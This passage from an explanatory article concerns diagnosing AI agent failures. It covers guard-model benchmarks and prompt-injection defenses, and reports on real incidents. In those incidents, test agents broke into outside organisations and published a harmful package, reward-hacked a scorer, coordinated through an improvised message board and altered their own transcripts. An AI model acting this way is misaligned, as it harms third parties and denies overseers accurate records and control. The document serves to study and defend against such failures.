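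The label "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" best fits the payment to the coworker called Zhang Wei, because its definition mentions both ambiguous instructions and spending money. Flawed planning and wrong parameters also fit, but the developer can at least learn from the first label that the agent should have asked, which may be enough to choose a repair.

### Writing runs to fit the labels

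Real harmful runs are expensive to collect and often contain private data, so the researchers had language models write the training runs. The process starts with the diagnosis:

1. The software picks a source, a failure mode and a harm independently of one another. It also decides whether the agent will handle the danger safely or give in to it, and selects some tools from a library of about 10,000.
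2. A planning model invents a task that suits these choices and sets the exact point at which the danger appears.
3. Other models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' results. If the danger is supposed to come from a tool, the model that writes the tool's result inserts the harmful material at the planned step.
4. Code checks the structure of the run, and a language model checks that the events match the chosen labels.

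About 52% of the runs passed the checks. The rest had faults such as missing turns, unreadable tool arguments or events that didn't match their labels. Independent sampling probably caused some of these mismatches, because it can give the planner awkward combinations to build a story around, such as a malicious user causing psychological harm by making the agent waste computing time.

The researchers then fine-tuned small open models with between four and eight billion parameters. If $x_i$ is a run and $y_i$ the correct answer, training minimises

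$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

so the model learns to give the correct answer a high probability. The researchers released separate models for the safe/unsafe verdict and for the three labels.

This method can produce any number of labelled examples of rare failures, which no team of annotators could do. But the guard model learns to infer the plan used to write each run. The "agent" in an unsafe training run fails because that plan requires it to, whereas a deployed agent's mistakes follow no such plan. Runs generated entirely from a plan could also have the recognisable wording that Xu and Gao found in planted errors.

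### Four models and ten experts label the test

*AgentDoG* tested the guard models on the first edition of ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs. These runs came from the same kind of pipeline as the training data but used a library containing none of the training tools, so a guard model cannot score well just by remembering which tools appeared in unsafe runs.

Four language models (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) gave each run a verdict and three labels. The majority decided each answer, and people settled ties. All four models gave the same verdict in 273 runs. People checked a fifth of those and found no errors. Two of ten experts independently reviewed each of the other 227 runs, and a third decided where they disagreed.

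The amount of human checking therefore depended mainly on whether the models agreed that a run was unsafe, and much less on whether they agreed why. Three of the four labelling models were also tested, and they matched the final failure mode in 20%, 18% and 14% of the unsafe runs. If at least two of the four had voted for every final label, their scores would add up to at least 200%. Even if the fourth, DeepSeek, had matched every label, the total would be only 152%. Either people set many of the failure-mode labels, or the models gave different answers when tested than when labelling. Either way, the four-model vote was a weak basis for the failure-mode label.

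### Scores on two editions

On the first edition, AgentDoG's 4B verdict model judged 92.8% of the runs correctly, compared with 61.6% for the same model before training. Llama Guard 3, an older guard model for chat conversations, caught only 7% of the unsafe runs. The researchers say such guard models tend to miss unsafe steps in the middle of a run. The 4B diagnostic model correctly identified the source in 82.0% of the unsafe runs, the failure mode in 32.4% and the harm in 58.4%.

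*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a larger edition from the same laboratory, with 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe ones. The average run contains about two and a half times as much text as in the previous edition. In some runs, an early step that looks harmless, such as granting a permission, becomes dangerous only several turns later. The table also includes AgentDoG 1.5, the successor the laboratory released in May 2026.

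| Model | Runs in the test | Verdict | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 500 | 92.8% | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 500 | 90.0% | 41.6% | 20.4% | 30.8% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 1,000 | 64.0% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | 69.0% | 29.5% | 12.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 73.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B | 1,000 | 72.4% | 75.2% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
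| AgentDoG 1.5-4B, unified | 1,000 | 78.4% | 24.1% | 9.5% | 28.4% |

The fall from 92.8% to 64.0% is mostly due to false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that AgentDoG wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe runs in the first edition and 61% in the second. It still caught 89% of the unsafe runs, but that many false alarms would make it very annoying to use. In many of the safe runs, the agent resists a danger that it fails to resist in an unsafe run of the same scenario. AgentDoG may have flagged these safe runs because a danger was present, without giving enough weight to how the agent responded.

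GPT-5.2 also fell by 21 points, so the new edition is probably harder. But GPT-5.2 had an advantage on the first edition because it had helped set the labels, and Gemini 3 Flash, which hadn't, scored about 76% on both. That advantage can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B hadn't helped set the labels either and fell by 25 points.

Accuracy is lowest in every row for the failure mode, the label closest to the question of what the agent did wrong. Even AgentDoG 1.5-4B got it right in only about 137 of the 497 unsafe runs. A developer who chose repairs from its diagnoses would start from the wrong kind of mistake nearly three times out of four.

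The diagnostic scores also exclude unsafe runs that a guard model misses. AgentDoG 1.5-4B catches 80% of unsafe runs. If missing a run and naming the wrong failure mode are independent errors, it would both flag the run and name the correct failure mode for about 22% of unsafe runs. It also flags 35% of safe runs. The diagnostic prompt requires exactly one label from each list and doesn't include "none" as an option, so a false alarm would come with a diagnosis of a failure that never happened.

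The labels also don't show where the mistake happened, because ATBench gives each run one verdict and one set of labels and doesn't mark individual steps. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models that judge single steps, uses ATBench to test verdicts on whole runs.

### What the lead over general models shows

The AgentDoG models other than the unified one correctly name the source and the harm far more often than GPT-5.4 does. Much of this lead probably comes from learning how the laboratory uses its labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, on 2,000 new runs from the same pipeline. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 32% on the source, from 3% to 12% on the failure mode and from 8% to 32% on the harm, almost matching GPT-5.4's scores. Training on 2,000 examples probably did not give a small model GPT-5.4's general understanding of agents, but it could easily have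 taught the model which label the researchers prefer when several fit.

The smallest version of AgentDoG 1.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, correctly judged whether a run was safe only 60% of the time, well below GPT-5.4's 74%. Yet it named the source correctly in 66% of unsafe runs, about twice GPT-5.4's rate. Since it often can't tell whether a run is unsafe, its higher score on sources probably doesn't reflect a better understanding of causes.

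The general models also had less guidance than the annotators. Under the annotation rules, the source is the earliest factor that made the run unsafe, and annotators should prefer the label most central to the chain of causes. The published test prompt includes the categories but not these rules. Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, named the correct failure mode in only 3.6% of unsafe runs, while a random choice among the 14 labels would be right 7% of the time. A score below chance suggests that the model used the labels differently from the annotators or didn't answer in the required format.

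AgentDoG's training may also have fitted one version of the pipeline too closely. Between the two editions, its accuracy in identifying the source fell by 35 points, while GPT-5.2's fell by 12. In identifying the failure mode, AgentDoG still led GPT-5.4 by 3 points, but that is about 15 runs and could easily be chance. AgentDoG 1.5-4B leads by a much clearer 14 points, but its training data again came from an updated version of the pipeline that produced the test.

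There is some evidence that the training carries over to other runs. The 2,000 examples also raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, from 81.0% to 87.6%. But this test covered only the safe/unsafe verdict. Testing the diagnoses similarly would require natural failures with independently chosen labels. The general models in these comparisons date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

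A model that has learned a developer's conventions is still useful. A company could choose its own labels, train a small model to apply them consistently and run it far more cheaply than a frontier model. The results are much stronger evidence for this use than for the claim that AgentDoG has a deeper understanding of why agents fail.

### Why the failure mode is so hard to name

Failure modes are hard to classify partly because people don't agree on them either. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students who work on agent safety to label 50 unsafe runs independently. On average, the students matched the benchmark's source and harm labels 84.7% of the time each, but its failure-mode labels only 67.3% of the time. That is still far above AgentDoG 1.5's 27.5%, so ambiguity explains only part of the model's poor score.

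The students' answers also cast some doubt on the labels. Before releasing the larger edition, five members of the author team reviewed all 1,000 runs, with two people checking each one. They changed 67 of the 497 failure-mode labels, or 13%. The students, working independently, differed from the final labels in 33% of their answers. As with TRAIL, reviewing existing labels probably hid some disagreement.

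Each run gets only one label from each list, so annotators have to choose between reasonable answers. In one run in *AgentDoG*, a user asks an agent to find the most active member of a workplace group and congratulate that person on WhatsApp. A tool result contains hidden commands to send material to a phone number. The agent writes that it won't obey, but later sends screenshots to an unverified number and then congratulates the wrong person.

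The benchmark labels the source of this run's failure as indirect prompt injection, the failure mode as misuse of a tool in a specific context, and the harm as "functional and opportunity harm", which means that the agent did its job badly. The source is clear, but another annotator might choose unauthorised disclosure as the failure mode and, because of the screenshots, privacy harm as the harm. A guard model that gave those answers would be marked wrong on two of the three labels, although its account might be more useful to the company whose screenshots had leaked.

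Tool failures are especially hard to classify. When the correct failure mode was choosing a malicious tool, AgentDoG identified it in 5.6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 16.7% and Qwen3.5-397B in 22.2%. These percentages match 1, 3 and 4 successes out of 18, so the ranking means little, but all three did badly. In one example, AgentDoG and three general models all recognised that the run was unsafe but missed the malicious tool, choosing broader labels such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" instead.

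The results for sources of risk show the same tendency. GPT-5.4 identified 74% of the runs in which the user gave malicious instructions, but almost none of those in which the tool was malicious. AgentDoG identified 24% of the runs with malicious tools. When an attacker had tampered with a tool's description, the models often classified the cause as the user's input or unreliable information.

These systematic errors can mislead developers who count labels over many runs to decide what to repair first. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in the totals, but a guard model that keeps labeling tool failures "unconfirmed action" will make missing confirmations look more common than they are. The developer may then add confirmation screens while the malicious tool stays in use.

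### AgentDoG 1.5 and its unified version

*AgentDoG 1.5* changed the training in three ways. GPT-5.4 wrote a step-by-step rationale for every training example, so the new models learn to explain their reasoning before giving a label. The researchers then reduced the training set to about 1,000 examples and used reinforcement learning to improve the diagnostic model.

To select the examples, they first built pairs of answers, in which one answer recognises a danger and the other misses it. From these pairs they computed $\hat g_{\text{guard}}$, which represents the change in the model's parameters that would make it prefer the better answers. They then scored each example $z$ by

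$$s(z) = \hat g_z^{\top}\, \hat g_{\text{guard}}$$

where $\hat g_z$ represents the change that training on $z$ would produce. A high score means that the two changes point in similar directions. The method keeps the examples that should teach the model most about recognising danger and drops those that are irrelevant or would push it the other way.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight answers for each run and gets a separate reward for each correct label. The researchers normalise each reward across the eight answers before combining them. Suppose seven of the eight answers name the correct source and only one names the correct failure mode. The usual normalisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, gives each correct source a score of about 0.4 and the correct failure mode about 2.6, so the rarer success counts for much more. Adding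 up the raw rewards would give an answer with only the source right the same total as one with only the failure mode right.

The new models did much better at diagnosis. The failure-mode score rose from 16.5% to 27.5%, and the scores for the other two labels rose by more than 20 points each. Because the researchers changed the rationales, the selection of examples and the training method together, it's unclear which change helped most.

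As in the original AgentDoG, separate models produced the verdicts and the diagnoses, but the researchers also trained a unified model to produce both. On ATBench, its verdicts scored 78.4%, the best in the family, and it wrongly flagged only about 19% of the safe runs. On R-Judge, it scored 90.4%, slightly below the separate verdict model's 92.2%.

However, the unified model was the worst in the family at diagnosis. It named the correct failure mode in 9.5% of the unsafe runs, about half the rate of the 0.8-billion-parameter model. *AgentDoG 1.5* suggests that learning to identify the source, failure mode and harm gives a model a useful structure for deciding whether a run is safe. This is possible, but correct diagnoses can't be helping the unified model much, because its diagnoses are usually wrong. Practice at examining each run in more detail might improve its verdicts even if it chooses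 the wrong labels. The researchers say they lacked the resources to tune the model for diagnosis, so its low scores don't show that one model can't do both tasks well.

A developer who chose the model with the best safe/unsafe score would get the least reliable explanations, so each ability needs its own test.

### New kinds of agent need new labels

The original lists describe agents that use ordinary tools through a conversation. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three questions but adapts the answers to two other settings.

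OpenClaw agents work across sessions, messaging channels and outside services. The new labels for them include confusion about who sent a request, contaminated memory from an earlier session, and bypassing a required approval. A new harm category covers breaches of legal and audit requirements. The new labels for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cover malicious instructions in a code repository, compromised software packages, destructive changes to files and unsafe shell commands. For Codex, the researchers mostly gave existing labels a more specific meaning. For example, "corrupted tool feedback" now includes misleading test results.

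Each setting has a test set of 500 runs. After further training on the new formats, AgentDoG 1.5-4B gave the right verdict on 84.0% of the OpenClaw runs and 80.0% of the Codex runs. Both scores are higher than its 72.4% on the general edition. But 296 of the OpenClaw runs are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 59%.

More specific labels can make a diagnosis more useful. A developer who sees "approval bypass" knows which control to inspect, while "unconfirmed action" leaves several possibilities open. The training data for AgentDoG 1.5 now contains 21 failure modes, up from 14. But if people match the benchmark's choice only two thirds of the time with 14 options, they may find it even harder to agree when there are 21.

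## How investigators traced causes in real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The investigators had long records, including the agents' written reasoning. But they also found causes outside the agents' steps, including an open internet connection, test questions with no valid solution, and staff advice that an evaluation could continue.

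### Six runs at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

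In each run, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

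| Model | Runs | What its reasoning concluded about the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually, that the systems were real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | That it might be on the real internet, then that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | At first that the target was simulated, later that it was real | Stopped |

The Mythos 5 run is the clearest case of a model taking real systems for part of the exercise. The model planned to publish a harmful software package on a public registry, and noted early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine, and the year really was 2026.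 Mythos 5 never reconsidered, even when outside computers began installing the package. It took them for scripted participants in the exercise, but the package ran on 15 real systems.

The evidence about Opus 4.7 is weaker. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the systems were real, and in two it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic concludes that models that carried on after recognising a system as real always did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge. By Anthropic's own description, Opus 4.7's reasoning supports this in only two of the four runs. Even in those two, the written reasoning may not accurately reflect why the model carried on.

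### The setup or the model

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the agent. A good argument for this is that none of the six break-ins could have happened as they did with the connection closed, whatever Claude believed. Better judgement by the model would have achieved less, since even the research model, which behaved best, had compromised a company's application before it realised the target was real.

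But the open connection doesn't fully explain what happened, because Opus 4.7 could have limited the damage by stopping when it recognised the systems as real. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the other, as in the earlier examples where correcting either of two steps would have made the run succeed.

The influence of the prompt is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope, but nobody has reported testing this. An investigator could restart the same runs in a sealed environment, with and without such a list, although the environment would need a convincing imitation of the internet. It is also unclear whether newer models handle these situations better. Each of the three models faced a different scenario, so Anthropic is cautious about comparing them.

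The harmful package shows why investigators should separate the plan, the action and the permission. Mythos 5 planned to trick a fictional company into installing hostile software, which would have been legitimate inside a sealed exercise. The action was wrong because it used a registry that real people rely on. The open connection let the model carry it out. Anthropic says the lengths to which the model went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed about its environment, and plans more training in this area. Training alone would not close the connection, so another model that made a similar mistake could still use it.

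A guard model restricted to AgentDoG's labels could classify the prompt's false statement as wrong information. But it could have missed the most useful repair, closing a connection that should not have been open, because none of AgentDoG's risk sources covers that problem.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It has promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and to check the firms that supply its test environments more strictly. When it published its findings, it was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review would be valuable because Anthropic was investigating its own models, and a configuration error is a less worrying explanation for the company than a fault in Claude.

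### Connecting the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that the attacker was an AI agent but not which language model it ran on (Willison, 2026).

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the security team first tried to read the logs with two Claude models, but the provider's guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open model that it could run on its own hardware.

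OpenAI found its connection to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating an internal alert on July 19 about unusual activity linked to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to its technical report of August 2026. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

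This is strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately. It established whose agents were responsible, but investigators needed the agents' transcripts to explain why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Inferring a motive from many transcripts

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to reward hacking, earning credit in a way the task's designers did not intend. It says the agents went to Hugging Face to find the solutions to their tasks.

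OpenAI also invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion about why the agents acted as they did. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that would mark their answers) worked so that they could trick it.

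The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

To infer why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent's apparent reasons. An agent could have more than one reason.

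| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags don't show which motive mattered most. Since 97 agents had the first and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both, so the model also chose a primary motive for each agent. For about 60% of them, it was understanding or gaining access to the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs.

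Wijk and colleagues say that they had no time to check these classifications carefully and that the two main motives were often hard to separate. A record of another agent's run might contain a solution, but it might also show how the scorer treats an answer. The sample includes only agents that joined after others had made a breakthrough, so it may not represent the agents that started the search for Hugging Face credentials.

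Other evidence supports the METR and Redwood account. The agents on the board had already worked out how to compute the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. Many were also confident that their task had no valid solution. They lacked a way to make the flag appear legitimately obtained when it was scored, and much of their earlier work on the board aimed to solve this problem. This argument draws on what the agents did over several days as well as on the 60% and 30% figures.

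A developer who thought the agents were only looking for solutions might try to fix the problem mainly by hiding the answers, which would do little to stop an agent that was trying to deceive the scorer.

For most of these agents, the transcripts also rule out the explanation Anthropic gave for Claude. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did, but misgivings rarely changed an agent's behaviour.

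### How far the investigators could trust the records

An investigator who receives only a selection of transcripts may mistake a small part of an incident for the whole. During their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

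The investigators received a much larger set for their third visit and tested how complete it was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent responsible for each. They identified the agent in 99 cases, though in six of those they couldn't find the exact action. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is slightly too confident, because 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share just below 95%, but the set was clearly close to complete.

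A more serious problem in the larger set was that some agents had tampered with their transcripts. They made the record show a false result for a command, or a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained such changes. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output as "SPOOFTEST".

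A log of tool calls and results is therefore good evidence only if the agent can't interfere with the program that records it. Here the agents' reasoning helped to expose the false entries because the agents discussed the tampering openly. The investigators couldn't establish why the agents showed little interest in disguising their thoughts.

All the changes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtle changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators.

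Nobody could have read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, though they had doubts about them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

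Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand and caught several errors, but they expect that others remain and say they can't rule out deliberate deception by the model. They are therefore less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate manually. Their account of the sequence of events, which they could check against messages on the board, is probably more reliable than the exact shares of agents they report for each motive.

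### Causes beyond a single step

ExploitGym contained tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and both investigations treat this as an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This is only a correlation, since the unsolved tasks may also have been difficult in other ways. However, several agents wrote in their reasoning that they were looking for a way to cheat because the task was impossible, which supports the causal explanation.

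The agents also falsely believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They drew this conclusion from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it was reasonable because the task instructions also warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed. This misreading of the context helped cause the attack, but correcting it would hardly have fixed the problem, because the agents would probably still have cheated in a less noticeable way.

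Assigning responsibility to one agent is even harder. An agent that couldn't solve its task started the main message board on July 8 by asking for help. If it had given up instead, another agent would probably have started a similar board. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours before its message, without its knowledge, and agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other messages since May.

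That habit came partly from training, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found that models had earned rewards for exploiting faults in their environments. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. Investigators could see the resulting behaviour in a transcript from July, but they could not tell from it how the model had acquired that behaviour.

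People had also missed chances to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the shared server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server. It rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, the day before the new message boards appeared. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

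OpenAI has since made changes that address several of these causes. It disabled ExploitGym, restricted its research systems' network connections and removed the shared server from the environment where the agents had run. It also expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. OpenAI claims this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not assess that claim.

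OpenAI also ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment in either company's investigation. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside an ExploitGym task. In preliminary tests, replacing the bare research setup with the harness and system prompt that customers use cut the rate by a factor of more than 100, which suggests the setup had a very large effect on the agents' behaviour. Because OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

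The test may not apply to the main model in the attack either. OpenAI locked that model away after the incident and told the METR and Redwood team that its own researchers could no longer use it. This containment is sensible, but it prevents investigators from replaying the agents' decisions with a different prompt or a solvable task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

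## Stopping an action before it runs

The investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic knew what their agents had done before they began looking for causes. A guardrail that checks an action before it runs has only the history $H_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$, without the action's result or the run's outcome. No step can yet be decisive in the sense that Zhang and colleagues defined, because nothing has failed. The guardrail can only assess whether the information available to the agent so far justifies the action.

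For some mistakes, it is better to ask whether the action could have been stopped before it ran. In the Zhang Wei run, evidence that the agent was guessing was already in the context before the payment tool ran. Other dangers, such as the harmless-looking permissions in some ATBench runs, are hard to see in advance.

The check also has to be quick because the agent waits for it, which leaves no time for dozens of replays. A false alarm does more harm here than in a review of finished runs because it interrupts somebody's work.

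### A guard model for single actions

A guard model that judges finished runs well may judge single actions poorly. *StepGuard* reports that the original AgentDoG judged proposed actions correctly 52.5% of the time, averaged over two tests, compared with 79.3% for the general model it was trained from. In the paper's error analysis, AgentDoG caught almost every unsafe example but approved only about a quarter of the safe ones.

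StepGuard, a four-billion-parameter model from the same laboratory, was built for both jobs. Before a tool call runs, it receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier actions and results, and the proposed call. Given this input $X$, it can produce four outputs:

$$(\hat{Y}, \hat{B}, \hat{R}, \hat{S}) = G_\theta(X)$$

The verdict $\hat{Y}$ is either safe or unsafe. $\hat{B}$ records whether the context contains a source of risk, $\hat{R}$ gives its type, and $\hat{S}$ is the number of the unsafe step. The prompt calls for a step number only when StepGuard reviews a finished run, since before execution the only action to judge is the proposed one. StepGuard doesn't output a failure mode, which is the label AgentDoG 1.5 usually got wrong.

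StepGuard records its verdict separately from the source of the risk, so it can show that an agent handled a danger well. In one run, a user asks an agent to look up a trading signal for Tesla shares and publish it, but also tells it to ignore the data and announce a fraud investigation. The agent publishes only the verified signal. StepGuard correctly labels the run safe and still records the malicious instruction.

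The step labels come from the way the researchers built the training runs:

1. A language model plans a run in which one particular action is the first unsafe one.
2. The model acts out the plan, writing both the agent's actions and the tools' results.
3. The software returns to the point just before the unsafe action and has the model continue in two other ways. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it notices the danger and carries on with the task safely.
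4. The model also writes an ordinary run that uses the same tools with no danger present.

The safe and unsafe versions are identical up to the critical action, so a guard model can't tell them apart by detecting an attack. The ordinary runs make the model less likely to treat a payment tool as suspicious in itself.

However, one model, GLM-5.1, planned the runs, acted them out, labelled each action and scored the results for quality. The quality checks were strict, and only 31% of the groups of runs in one large batch passed, but a consistent error by GLM-5.1 could pass all of them. The best evidence that the training carries over comes from a separate set of 100 hand-labelled runs from an NVIDIA dataset, where StepGuard approved 76% of the safe runs and caught 88% of the unsafe ones.

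### Balancing caution against usefulness

After its first round of training, StepGuard was too cautious. It caught 91% of unsafe examples but approved only 69% of safe ones. The researchers corrected this with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each example, and each answer gets half the reward for the right verdict and the other half for also naming the right risk source.

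The method then gives more weight to whichever kind of example the model is getting wrong more often. Let $\Delta$ be its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones. If the target is equal accuracy, the weight on each safe example is

$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0)$$

with $\lambda = 2$. A gap as large as the one after the first round, $\Delta = -0.22$, would give safe examples about 1.4 times their normal weight. If the model became too permissive, a matching formula would raise the weight on unsafe examples instead. A second factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

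Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the balanced version approved 78% of safe examples instead of 75%, and caught 86% of unsafe ones instead of 88%. In live tests, the agent completed 5 to 7 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks, while the share of attacks that got through rose by only 0.3 points. An agent makes several tool calls in each task, so a small change in the guard's caution can affect whether it finishes the task.

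The live tests ran the same agent with and without StepGuard. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and messaging assistants while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read. AgentDyn is similar but has longer and less predictable tasks. In AgentHarm, the harmful request comes from the user.

| Test | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Useful tasks, no guard | Useful tasks, StepGuard |
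|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the harm columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For AgentHarm, they give a score for carrying out malicious requests.

The paper's main claim is that StepGuard reduces successful attacks by 77% while lowering useful work by 2.8 points. This average covers AgentDojo and AgentDyn but excludes AgentHarm, where StepGuard kept the agent from completing about a quarter of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have completed. The researchers acknowledge that no guard they tested did well on AgentHarm. They didn't test attackers who knew about StepGuard and tailored their instructions to get past it.

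The check took 0.6 seconds per tool call on AgentDojo, or about 7% of the total time for a task. When StepGuard blocks a call, it prompts the agent to reconsider but doesn't pass on the reasoning behind the block.

Of StepGuard's 307 false alarms in tests on recorded runs and actions, 44% were for harmless uses of sensitive tools and another 26% were for cases where the agent had safely handled a suspicious input. The matched training runs were meant to prevent both mistakes, so the training at best reduced them. The main tests also score only the verdict, so they don't show how often StepGuard names the right source of risk.

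### Hiding the user's request

Other guards, designed for indirect prompt injection, test whether the user's request or some untrusted text is causing the tool call. They change what the model sees and check how this affects the call, instead of asking a model whether the action looks dangerous.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request. If an injected instruction has taken over the agent, the request should hardly matter any more. Writing $T_u$ for the user's task, $A$ for the earlier actions and $O'$ for tool results that contain an injection, they expect a successful attack to satisfy

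$$P(a_{t+1} \mid T_u, A, O') \approx P(a_{t+1} \mid O')$$

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the tool results but without the user's task or the agent's earlier actions. It replaces the task with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send a password to a stranger. In the second run, the model has no reason to summarise the emails because it can't see the user's request, but it may still try to send the password. If the agent proposes a similar call in the original run, MELON raises an alarm.

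The two runs can make the same tool call at different times, because the real agent may finish the summary before turning to the injected task. MELON therefore keeps every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call with the whole list. It converts the calls to vectors and measures how similar they are, so it can match calls despite small differences in wording.

MELON doesn't raise an alarm merely because the masked run produces a tool call. Many injections don't influence the real agent, and stopping it each time would needlessly interrupt its work.

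Combined with a defence that adds protective text to the prompt, MELON cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, and the agent still completed 69% of its tasks. However, MELON may also flag calls the user wanted as attacks. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill includes instructions to pay a certain account, the masked run may propose the same payment.

### Measuring the pull of each source

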